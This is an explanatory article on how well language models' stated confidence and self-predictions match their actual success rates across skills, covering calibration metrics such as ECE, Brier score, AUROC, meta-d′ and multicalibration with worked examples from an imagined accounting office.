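# Do AI systems' predictions of their own failures match their actual reliability on each skill?

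## What is a self-prediction, and what is it checked against?

A self-prediction is an AI system's estimate of how likely it is to answer a question correctly, complete a task, or do well at a whole kind of work. Most research on the subject concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A person who asks such a program to repair some software can also ask how likely the repair is to work. The answer is useful only if it matches what happens, and checking that requires a record of the program's successes and failures.

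*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical engineering: consistency, robustness, the severity of failures, and predictability, which is whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. Average accuracy does not measure predictability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not equally useful if only one is less confident on the 10% it gets wrong. The paper reviews the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finds dozens of test scores but no measure of whether confidence matched accuracy.

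### Success rates and error rates

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model can therefore answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. Its success rate on a question is the share of attempts it would get right if it were asked that question indefinitely.

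Researchers estimate that share from a limited number of attempts. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, drew 100 answers to each question and counted the correct ones, which leaves a standard error of at most five percentage points. A single attempt gives a much less precise estimate. When they tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on trivia, its success rates on the questions it got wrong in a single attempt covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

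A skill, for present purposes, is a defined kind of task on which one can measure a separate error rate: formal logic, say, or writing in the programming language Rust. To measure it, one collects questions of that kind, runs the model on them, and counts the share of wrong answers. (Where one skill ends and the next begins is often debatable.)

Suppose an accounting office uses an AI assistant to write spreadsheet formulas and read totals off photographed receipts. A clerk checks 100 answers of each kind and finds error rates of 5% for formulas and 30% for totals. Accuracy also varies among the receipts. The assistant reads cleanly printed ones correctly on every attempt, but reads one crumpled taxi receipt correctly six times in ten.

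### How uneven ability can be

A gap of that size between two skills is realistic. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, consists of short problems that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each problem targets a single skill and was kept only if at least three of four human raters solved it and at least one model from a trial panel got it wrong in four attempts. Every problem has three close variants, so the test has 136 families of four, or 544 prompts, across 20 kinds of task. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, without tools.

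The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, where a model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly all four times, for sixteen correct answers in total. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall on the strict score came from prompts that a model never got right in six attempts, and the other half came from prompts it got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

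The failures cluster by skill. Two language models sorted the wrong answers by cause, and classified 73% and 72% of them as errors of visual perception. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, reached 97.5% on the strict score for mathematical and algorithmic problems but 69.9% for vision. The gap was narrower for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 98.3% and 90.2%. Human raters showed the opposite order on the larger pool of candidate problems, getting 76% of the mathematical ones and 84% of the visual ones right, so a person's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to where a model will fail. The models' results come from problems that Kelly and colleagues picked because some model had failed them, so the gap between skills may be smaller in ordinary use, although 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting.

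A system whose reliability is uneven across skills is usually called "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) says that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively when users cannot tell where it is weak.

Users also carry trust over from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, an experiment with 240 people, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that people who rated the assistant's accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse in use than a weaker one, because people infer from its successes that it can answer questions it cannot. *When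 Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls inferring broad competence from one narrow success a fallacy of composition. A clerk who has seen an assistant produce good formulas for a month will tend to trust its work on receipts as well, unless something warns of the likely errors.

### One answer, one question, one skill

How to check a model's self-prediction depends on what it predicts. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) distinguished two kinds in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular answer it has been shown is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it gives that it would answer a question correctly, before it is shown any answer. They checked P(IK) against the share of sampled answers that were right. In a footnote, they caution that a model that appears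 to have learned which questions it can answer may only have learned which questions are hard for everybody.

Yang and colleagues call the two checks response calibration and capability calibration. Calibration means agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. The assistant reads the taxi receipt correctly 60% of the time, but this time it reads 43.50 as 48.50. For response calibration, the ideal confidence in that answer is zero, because the answer is wrong. For capability calibration, the ideal answer to "would you read this receipt correctly?" is still 60%.

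Checking a prediction of one kind against the outcome of the other gives misleading scores. Suppose the assistant predicts 0.6 for the taxi receipt, which is exactly its success rate, and the clerk scores the prediction by its squared distance from a single outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The penalty is 0.16 six times in ten and 0.36 four times in ten, for an average of 0.24. Against the success rate itself, the penalty is zero. Yang and colleagues prove that for any success rate p, the difference between the average penalty against a single outcome and the penalty against the success rate is p(1 − p), the variance of the outcome. Checking against one attempt therefore adds a penalty for chance, which is largest on questions where the model succeeds about half the time.

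The third kind of prediction covers a whole skill. The clerk asks the assistant what share of receipts it misreads and compares the answer with the measured 30%. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested a version of this by asking models to rate their skill at a task from a description of it. The ratings were comparatively unreliable predictors of success.

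In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested self-prediction on nine evaluations. One measures capability and the rest measure behaviour, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. For each evaluation, they measured a rate under many conditions, for example one rate per exam subject, and asked the model to predict each rate. The main score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is high when the subjects with higher predictions also have higher measured rates. They also asked the model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", because a prediction that fits any such system is not evidence that the model knows about itself in particular.

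They also allowed for error in the measured failure rates. If a system misreads 30 receipts in a sample of 100, its measured failure rate is 30%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Predictions of 27% and 33% would fit this result equally well, and only a larger sample could show which is closer to the true rate.

### Before, during and after the attempt

The information a model can base its prediction on depends on when it is asked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which an engineer wants to give a bug in a login service to a coding agent, a language model that works in steps by reading files, editing them and running commands. The estimated chance of success is 72% before work starts, 78% partway through and 92% for the finished patch. A final reviewer told to look for bugs still estimates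 85%, but the patch fails.

In their experiments, the estimates come from separate runs of the same model that does the work, so the runs differ in information but not in ability. The first run sees the task description and can read the code but not execute it. Others see the work so far at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and the last sees the complete patch. The first estimate can help someone decide whether to commit resources, the middle ones whether to stop a failing attempt, and the last whether to accept the result without a human check.

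Before an attempt there is no answer to judge, so the best possible prediction is the model's success rate on the question. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, call estimates made at this stage in-advance confidence, as opposed to after-the-fact confidence. On longer programming tasks, they also asked for a new estimate after every tool call (each time the model ran a command or opened a file), up to 70 per task. Reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they reply, can solve a short task in full before giving their "advance" estimate, so Barkan and colleagues switched the reasoning off for short tasks.

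*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) borrows two terms from research on human memory, calling the estimate made before solving a "feeling of knowing" and the one made after a "judgement of learning". The earlier estimate costs less because the model doesn't have to generate an answer first, but it was only weakly calibrated in the two models Kale tested. The accounting office would use the early estimate to decide whether the clerk reads the taxi receipt in the first place, and the late one to decide whether the clerk checks 48.50 against the receipt.

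### Ways to read confidence

The most direct method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a probability, in words or numbers. This requires no access to the model's internals, and for many widely used models it is the only measure available to outsiders, as Kumaran (2026) notes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

Researchers can get token probabilities without asking the model for a prediction, because it computes them as it writes. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. Longer answers get smaller products simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often take the root that corresponds to the number of tokens. Here the cube root gives 0.88. The result still applies only to a particular wording. A model may give a fact high probability overall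 but split it between "Washington" and "George Washington", which is why Kadavath and colleagues preferred questions with lettered options, where each answer is a single token.

A model's behavior can also signal that it may fail. It may hedge, refuse, or offer alternatives, and users read these cues. On their test, Kelly and colleagues found hedges in 39% of the failed prompts for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They did not count hedges in right answers, so their results don't show whether any of these models hedge more often when they are wrong.

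Some experiments infer a model's confidence from choices that have consequences, instead of asking the model to state it. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming contracts that paid one dollar for success and cost one dollar for failure. If the chance of success is p, the expected profit is 2p − 1 dollars, so a model that maximises profit accepts a contract when it believes p is above one half. Its decisions therefore show whether its confidence is above or below one half. In the Delegate Game from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen, and the aim is for the pair to get as many right answers as possible. A model with usable information about its own confidence should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

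A model's choices can also reflect things other than its estimate of its own ability. Some of the models Ackerman tested hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. In the contract experiment, many large models turned down far more work after a few failures, but their stated chances of success barely changed. This suggests caution about losses more than a new view of their ability.

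Kumaran compared the signals on the same questions. A model first answered and stated its confidence, then later chose whether to give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right, whereas token probability predicted both about equally well. Results for one signal therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. If the office's assistant states 90% confidence in its total of 48.50 for the taxi receipt, the clerk has better evidence that the assistant would stand by that total than that the total matches the receipt.

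## How does calibration differ from predicting one's own failures?

Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a share p of the answers it gives with that confidence are right: P(correct | confidence = p) = p. A useful prediction of failure also has to pick out the particular answers or questions that are likely to go wrong. A perfectly calibrated model can fail to do this, and some common metrics do not reveal the difference.

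### The standard metrics

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most direct measure of calibration. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten ranges of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of its answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

The sum runs over the groups, n is the number of answers in a group, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose the accounting office's assistant gives 50 receipt totals at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then gives 50 more at 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

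The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (f − c)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the lowest expected score only by stating the true probabilities.

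Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a review of methods for studying how well people judge their own performance, give a decomposition of the Brier score that they credit to Murphy. If q is the overall share of right answers, and a is the share within a group of n answers that all have confidence f, then:

Brier = q(1 − q) + (1/N) Σ n(f − a)² − (1/N) Σ n(a − q)²

The first term is the variance of the outcomes, which depends only on how often the model is right. The second is calibration error, with the gaps between confidence and accuracy squared. The third, resolution, measures how much accuracy varies between groups of answers with different confidence levels. It is subtracted, so more variation improves the score.

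AUROC measures only this sorting. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(confidence if right > confidence if wrong) + ½ P(the two are equal)

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.6. Of the six possible pairs, the right answer has higher confidence in four and lower confidence in one. The remaining pair is a tie, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

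AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so the values themselves can be badly off. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. That person's AUROC is a perfect 1, but anyone who took the 99% literally would trust every wrong answer.

### A calibrated model that gives no warning

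*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) contrasts two hypothetical models. Model A's confidence is always 90%, and it is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and its confidence is 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Their metrics are as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.074 |
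| Outcome variance | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Calibration term of the Brier score | 0 | 0.074 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 |

All of Model A's answers fall into one group, where confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so its ECE is 0. Its right and wrong answers all tie on confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

Model B's confidence is 0.05 too low on 80% of its answers and 0.60 too high on the other 20%, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. Its AUROC is 1 because it gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.074.

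Suppose a clerk checks every answer in which the model has less than 80% confidence. In 100 answers, Model A makes ten mistakes and the clerk checks none of them. Model B makes twenty, and the clerk checks exactly those twenty. Moving the threshold doesn't help with Model A, because at any threshold the clerk checks either all of its answers or none.

Model B's fault is also easier to repair. Its whole Brier score comes from calibration error, so someone with a record of its past answers could reduce the score to zero by replacing 95% with 100% and 60% with 0%. Relabelling can't improve Model A's confidence, because Model A gives every answer the same confidence, whether right or wrong.

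Yang and colleagues tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The model succeeded on only 1.9% of attempts, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.38. They then applied isotonic regression, which uses results on separate training questions to adjust the stated numbers while preserving their order. The ECE fell to 0.014, while the rank correlation between confidence and the success rate on each question stayed at about 0.1. The adjusted confidence was correctly low for nearly every answer, but it was of little use for finding the few questions the model could answer.

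Models can also state nearly constant confidence without any adjustment. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) studied how six models attribute answers to authors of different ages. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 5.2. Three other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Stated confidence predicted which model was answering much better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

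The Brier score ranks Model B ahead of Model A, but it can also rank highly a model that gives no warning of its mistakes. A third model that assigns 99% confidence to every answer and is right 99% of the time would score 0.0099, far better than Model B, because it makes few mistakes. ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. If there are only two groups, split at 50% confidence, all of Model B's answers fall in the upper one, where average confidence is 88% and accuracy is 80%. The measured error drops from 0.16 to 0.08 because underconfidence on right answers partly cancels overconfidence on wrong ones.

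Researchers disagree about which property matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration, because it doesn't measure whether the confidence numbers are accurate as probabilities. Cacioli recommends choosing models whose confidence is informative about correctness over models with a lower ECE. Which property a user needs depends on the decision. A clerk with time to check twenty answers needs the answers most likely to be wrong ranked first. If the clerk instead accepts any answer with less than a 50% risk of error, the probabilities themselves must be correct. Using Model B, that clerk would accept all of its mistakes. Both *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) report a calibration metric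 alongside AUROC for this reason.

### Why meta-d′ does not fit open-ended answers

AUROC tends to rise with accuracy on the task itself, which is a problem when comparing skills. Fleming and Lau illustrate this with a person who guesses blindly between two options. Half the answers are right by luck, and the person has no way to tell which ones. A lower AUROC on receipts than on formulas might therefore mean only that receipts are harder for the assistant.

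Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′. It starts from d′, which describes how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a model labels 84% of positive film reviews and 16% of negative ones as positive. The two z values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2. The model also rates its confidence in each label. An ideal observer would use all the available information when rating confidence, and meta-d′ is the d′ that observer would need to produce the same ratings. If meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.7, and the confidence ratings do not reflect 30% of the information behind the choices.

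Servajean and Servajean applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks: telling positive sentences from negative ones, telling spoken sentences from written ones, and detecting whether someone had removed a "the". Each estimate used 10,000 or 20,000 sentences. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90. Across the nine pairs of model and task, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′, so it largely followed ability at the task. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks although the ratio did not differ significantly. DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences had a higher AUROC but a lower ratio than Mistral on spoken and written ones.

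The correction works only when there are two fixed alternatives. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on data from people and still recommends the meta-d′ ratio as a default, but notes that most of the measures apply only to two-choice tasks. A model asked "Who wrote this symphony?" can answer with any name, so there are no hits and false alarms from which to calculate d′.

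In an earlier version of the paper, Cacioli relabeled every answer as "right" or "wrong" and treated these as the two alternatives, but later withdrew this analysis. With this relabeling, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1 however well confidence tracks correctness. The remaining differences between models mostly reflected how much confidence varied on right answers compared with wrong ones.

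*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) also rules out meta-d′ for open-ended questions. It describes a simpler test in which a model says yes or no when asked if it knows the answer, and researchers compare how often it says yes when its answer is right and when it is wrong. Fleming and Lau had already warned that converting such rates into a d′ assumes normal curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. That assumption is known to be false, so the result can shift with a general tendency to say yes.

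Cacioli's replacement comes from information theory. It divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

Model A scores 0 because its answers are equally likely to be right at any confidence level, while Model B scores 1 because its confidence always shows whether an answer is right. When Cacioli used token probabilities as the confidence signal for four small open models on trivia questions, the scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.30. Llama-3-8B-Base scored highest. Dropping the less confident half of answers also helped that model most, raising its accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0%. The new measure ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC.

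Metrics of this kind can only be as good as the marking behind them. Cacioli's original automatic marker rejected 53% of the answers that human judges accepted from one model and 26% of those from another, largely because it failed to recognise a correct name inside a longer sentence. With the faulty marks, the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence appeared (a rank correlation of −1.00). After correction, the correlation weakened to −0.80 on one set of questions and was zero on the other.

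### Confidence in an answer and ability on a question

All the calculations so far compare confidence with the outcome of a single answer. Yang and colleagues call this response calibration, and contrast it with capability calibration, which compares confidence with the model's success rate on the question. Write s for the stated confidence, c for the outcome of one attempt (1 or 0), and p for the success rate over indefinitely many attempts. For each question, the two losses are:

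Response loss = (s − c)²

Capability loss = (s − p)²

Averaging each loss over all questions gives a response Brier score and a capability Brier score. Yang and colleagues prove that the two differ on average by p(1 − p). For a fixed s, the expected response loss is s² − 2sp + p, because c is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so c² = c. The capability loss is s² − 2sp + p², which is smaller by p − p², or p(1 − p).

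On a question that the model solves 70% of the time, a prediction of 0.7 has an expected response loss of 0.21 and a capability loss of 0. A prediction of 0.9 has losses of 0.25 and 0.04. The difference between the two losses is 0.21 in both cases because it equals p(1 − p), where p is the model's 70% success rate, and so does not depend on the prediction.

Over enough attempts, the two losses rank methods of advance prediction in the same order, but with one attempt per question, luck can change the ranking. Yang and colleagues simulated this 100,000 times for three methods. These were the model's stated confidence, the probability it gave the token "Yes" when asked whether it could answer, and an activation probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict success. In six of 21 combinations of model and question set, the method that scored best against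 single attempts could differ from the one that scored best against 100 attempts. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, this happened in 12.3% of simulations on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and in 6.0% on harder problems from the AIME mathematics contest.

The theorem assumes that the confidence stays the same whichever answer the model produces. A judge who sees the answer can reduce response loss to zero by giving 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. But on the question the model solves 70% of the time, the capability loss of those scores averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², which is 0.21 again, because whether one answer is right is a noisy estimate of the model's success rate.

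Even a perfect judgment of a single attempt can mislead someone who wants to know whether repeated attempts would help. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in sixteen. But its first attempt fails 90% of the time, and a perfect judge would give that failed attempt a 0. Using 0 as p predicts failure however many times the model tries.

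Yang and colleagues measured error as the mean squared difference between each problem's predicted and actual pass@k. They compared an always-correct verdict on one answer with an activation probe given only the question.

| Model and predictor | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 64 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, perfect verdict | 0.035 | 0.080 | 0.097 | 0.340 |
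| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, probe | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.109 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-8B, perfect verdict | 0.054 | 0.154 | 0.052 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe | 0.047 | 0.013 | 0.058 | 0.299 |
| gpt-oss-20b, perfect verdict | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.107 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-20b, probe | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.097 | 0.058 |

At 64 attempts, the imperfect probe gave better predictions than the perfect verdict for every model on both sets. Predictions from the measured success rate had errors below 0.004 throughout, as expected, because pass@k follows from that rate. The probe was still much less accurate than this on AIME, and when Yang and colleagues combined its predictions into a curve for a whole set of problems, the curve often did not match the real one.

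Success rates also help divide a limited number of attempts among questions. If a question has success rate p, then after k attempts, one more adds p(1 − p)ᵏ to the chance of solving it at least once. At a success rate of 0.7, the first three attempts add 0.70, 0.21 and 0.063. At 0.2, they add 0.20, 0.16 and 0.128. The best way to divide four attempts between these two questions is therefore two each. A verdict on a finished answer can't guide the first allocation, because producing the answer uses an attempt.

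Capability loss also separates two ways Model A could fail 10% of the time while predicting 90% for every question. In the first, it solves each question on 90% of attempts, and its failures are pure chance. The constant 90% is then the best possible advance prediction, with a capability loss of 0. In the second, it always solves nine questions in ten and never solves the tenth. The same prediction now has a capability loss of 0.09, and a model that could identify the questions it never solves could have predicted every failure. Scored against single attempts, both cases give an ECE of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.09. A low AUROC for advance predictions is therefore not enough to show that a model lacks self-knowledge, because its failures may be impossible to predict.

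### What self-prediction adds

A self-prediction is a claim about one particular model, often made before there is any answer to inspect. Yang and colleagues ask the model, "How likely are you to answer the question correctly?" and offer ten probability ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Capability loss is the right way to score the reply, but a good score does not show that the model used any knowledge of itself.

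The caution from Kadavath and colleagues applies here, because a model's predictions may reflect only which questions are hard for everybody. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) separates a model's confidence from population difficulty, meaning how hard a problem is for a reference group. A model can have high confidence on a problem that the group finds hard, or low confidence on one that the group finds easy. When confidence and population difficulty agree, knowing how the group performs is enough to make the prediction. For example, someone who has never seen the office's assistant at work, but knows that software reads crumpled receipts correctly about 60% of the time, would predict 0.6 for the taxi receipt and have a capability loss of zero.

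Self-knowledge can improve on a forecast based on general difficulty only where the model differs from other systems. Suppose most systems read handwritten receipts correctly half the time, but this assistant does so 95% of the time. A forecast based on general difficulty would be 0.5, with a capability loss of (0.95 − 0.5)², or about 0.20. If the assistant knew its own success rate, it would predict 0.95 and have a capability loss of zero.

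Evidence suggests that models rely heavily on general cues. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' ratings of their own certainty with how famous each question's subject was, and with whether the model had known the fact in an earlier test. Models tended to rate their certainty 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the low-certainty items, ratings were slightly higher for facts the model had known, but prior knowledge explained only about 2% of the variation. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained two large models to predict their own and each other's success on exam questions, and found little sign that either had an advantage in predicting itself, even when the researchers hid the answers. Testing whether a prediction is really about the model requires a comparison with another predictor, which none of the metrics above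 includes.

A prediction for a whole skill can be wrong for different reasons. Fleming and Lau warn that a single overall self-rating cannot separate a general tendency to rate oneself highly from an inability to judge one's own performance. If the assistant predicts that it will misread 10% of receipts and the measured rate is 30%, it may be too optimistic about everything, or it may be unaware of a weakness in reading photographs. Predictions for several skills can help distinguish these explanations, provided each is checked against its own error rate. For example, if an office needs equal numbers of formulas and totals, and the measured error rates are 5% and 30%, an assistant that predicts 17.5% for both would be exactly right overall but off by 12.5 percentage points on each skill.

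## Can a model be calibrated overall and wrong about each skill?

A model can be calibrated overall and wrong about each skill if it is overconfident on one skill and underconfident on another, because the two errors can cancel when researchers score all the answers together. Scoring them together can also produce a good AUROC even when confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones within any single skill.

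### How pooling hides errors

Suppose the accounting office tests its assistant on 500 spreadsheet formulas and 500 handwritten expense forms. The assistant gets 475 formulas (95%) and 325 forms (65%) right, and it gives every answer 80% confidence. It is right on 800 of the 1,000 items, so the pooled ECE is 0. But its confidence is 15 percentage points too low on formulas and 15 points too high on forms. A clerk who relies on the 80% figure would expect 100 mistakes in the forms, but there are 175.

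The cancellation also depends on the mix of questions. If forms go from half to four fifths of the questions, overall accuracy falls to 71% while confidence stays at 80%, although the assistant is no worse at either skill.

*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four answers, two on each of two topics. The model has 80% confidence in every answer, and their true chances of being right are 60%, 70%, 90% and 100%. These average 80%, so the model is calibrated overall, but the average is 65% on the first topic and 95% on the second. The model is therefore overconfident for someone who asks only about the first topic.

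Real models often err in opposite directions like this. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to be underconfident on easy question sets and become more overconfident as difficulty rises. A test that mixes easy and hard skills will therefore contain both kinds of error.

If another assistant has the same accuracy but gives 95% confidence to every formula and 65% to every form, it is calibrated on both skills.

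| | 80% on everything | 95% on formulas, 65% on forms |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ECE | 0 | 0 |
| ECE on each skill | 0.15 | 0 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| AUROC within each skill | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pooled Brier score | 0.16 | 0.1375 |

The AUROC of 0.73 comes from comparing each of the 800 right answers with each of the 200 wrong ones, which makes 160,000 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 83,125 pairs, all of which pair a correct formula with an incorrect form. The two answers tie in 68,750 pairs, and the right answer has lower confidence in 8,125. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (83,125 + 34,375) / 160,000, or 0.73.

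Within each skill, every answer has the same confidence, so every pair of answers is tied and the AUROC is 0.5. A clerk who checks low-confidence answers would check all the forms and none of the formulas. That may be a sensible use of time, but the clerk could do the same knowing only the error rate for each skill.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the general formula:

Pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

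Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same skill. In the office's test, λ is 68,750 / 160,000, or 0.43, and the AUROC between skills is 0.91. The more skills a test covers, the smaller λ gets. With 20 skills of equal size and accuracy, λ is only 1/20. When a test covers many skills, the pooled AUROC therefore mostly reflects whether confidence is higher on the easier skills.

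The same thing happens when the groups are single questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compared several attempts at each question, using a confidence signal computed from token scores. The AUROC was 0.583 for pairs of attempts at the same question and 0.801 for pairs from different questions. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the second number because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

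Pooling can also change which assistant looks best. Suppose a third assistant gives high confidence to 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, on both formulas and forms. Its AUROC is 0.60 within each skill and when the skills are pooled. It therefore ranks below the assistant with a pooled AUROC of 0.73, even though that assistant cannot tell right answers from wrong ones within either skill.

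*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports a real case from tests of confidence signals on four groups of questions involving sound and images. Accuracy ranged from roughly 40% to over 80% across the groups. For answers from a Gemini model, a signal based on how much repeated answers differ had the best AUROC when all groups were pooled, 0.637, against 0.612 for a signal based on how well the model's reasoning matched the sounds and images. When each group was scored separately and the results were averaged, the first signal fell behind the second, with 0.602 against 0.610. The margins are small, but the paper attributes much of the first signal's pooled lead to the signal being higher on the easier groups.

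*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that a pooled ranking may hold only for a particular mix of groups. In its tests of one image classifier on 15 kinds of corrupted picture, the winner changed with the mix in one case, and three cases were undecided.

### Multicalibration and grouping loss

Multicalibration is calibration within each of many specified groups. For every group g and every confidence level p:

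P(correct | confidence = p, group = g) = p

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) credits the idea of multicalibration to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. The groups may overlap, so a question about a medical regulation can count under both medicine and law. Multicalibration is the same as ordinary calibration when a single group contains every question. If each question is its own group, confidence must equal the model's success rate on that question.

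No real system meets the condition exactly, so Fedorova and colleagues also give an approximate version. For each group, they average the squared gap between confidence and accuracy over the confidence levels:

Group error = Σ P(confidence = v | group) × (v − accuracy at v)²

The limit on this error is α/μ, where μ is the group's share of all questions and α is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. Dividing by μ makes the limit looser for rarer groups. The assistant that gives 80% to everything has an error of 0.15², or 0.0225, on each skill. Each skill makes up half of the test, so the assistant passes if α is at least 0.01125. With α set to 0.01125, a skill that made up 5% of the test would pass even if confidence on it were 47 points off. Someone who cares about a rare skill should check the error on that skill as well as whether the system passes.

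Multicalibration also depends on which groups the researcher lists. The assistant that gives 95% to formulas and 65% to forms is multicalibrated over those two skills, but it would fail if the office split the forms into neat and untidy ones. Fedorova and colleagues found a similar problem in a predictor of whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had answered correctly. They had already adjusted the predictor for calibration within each topic. Among computer-security answers with 70% to 80% confidence, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% on the remaining 53 answers. Average confidence was about 76% in both sets. The samples are small, but a 40-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

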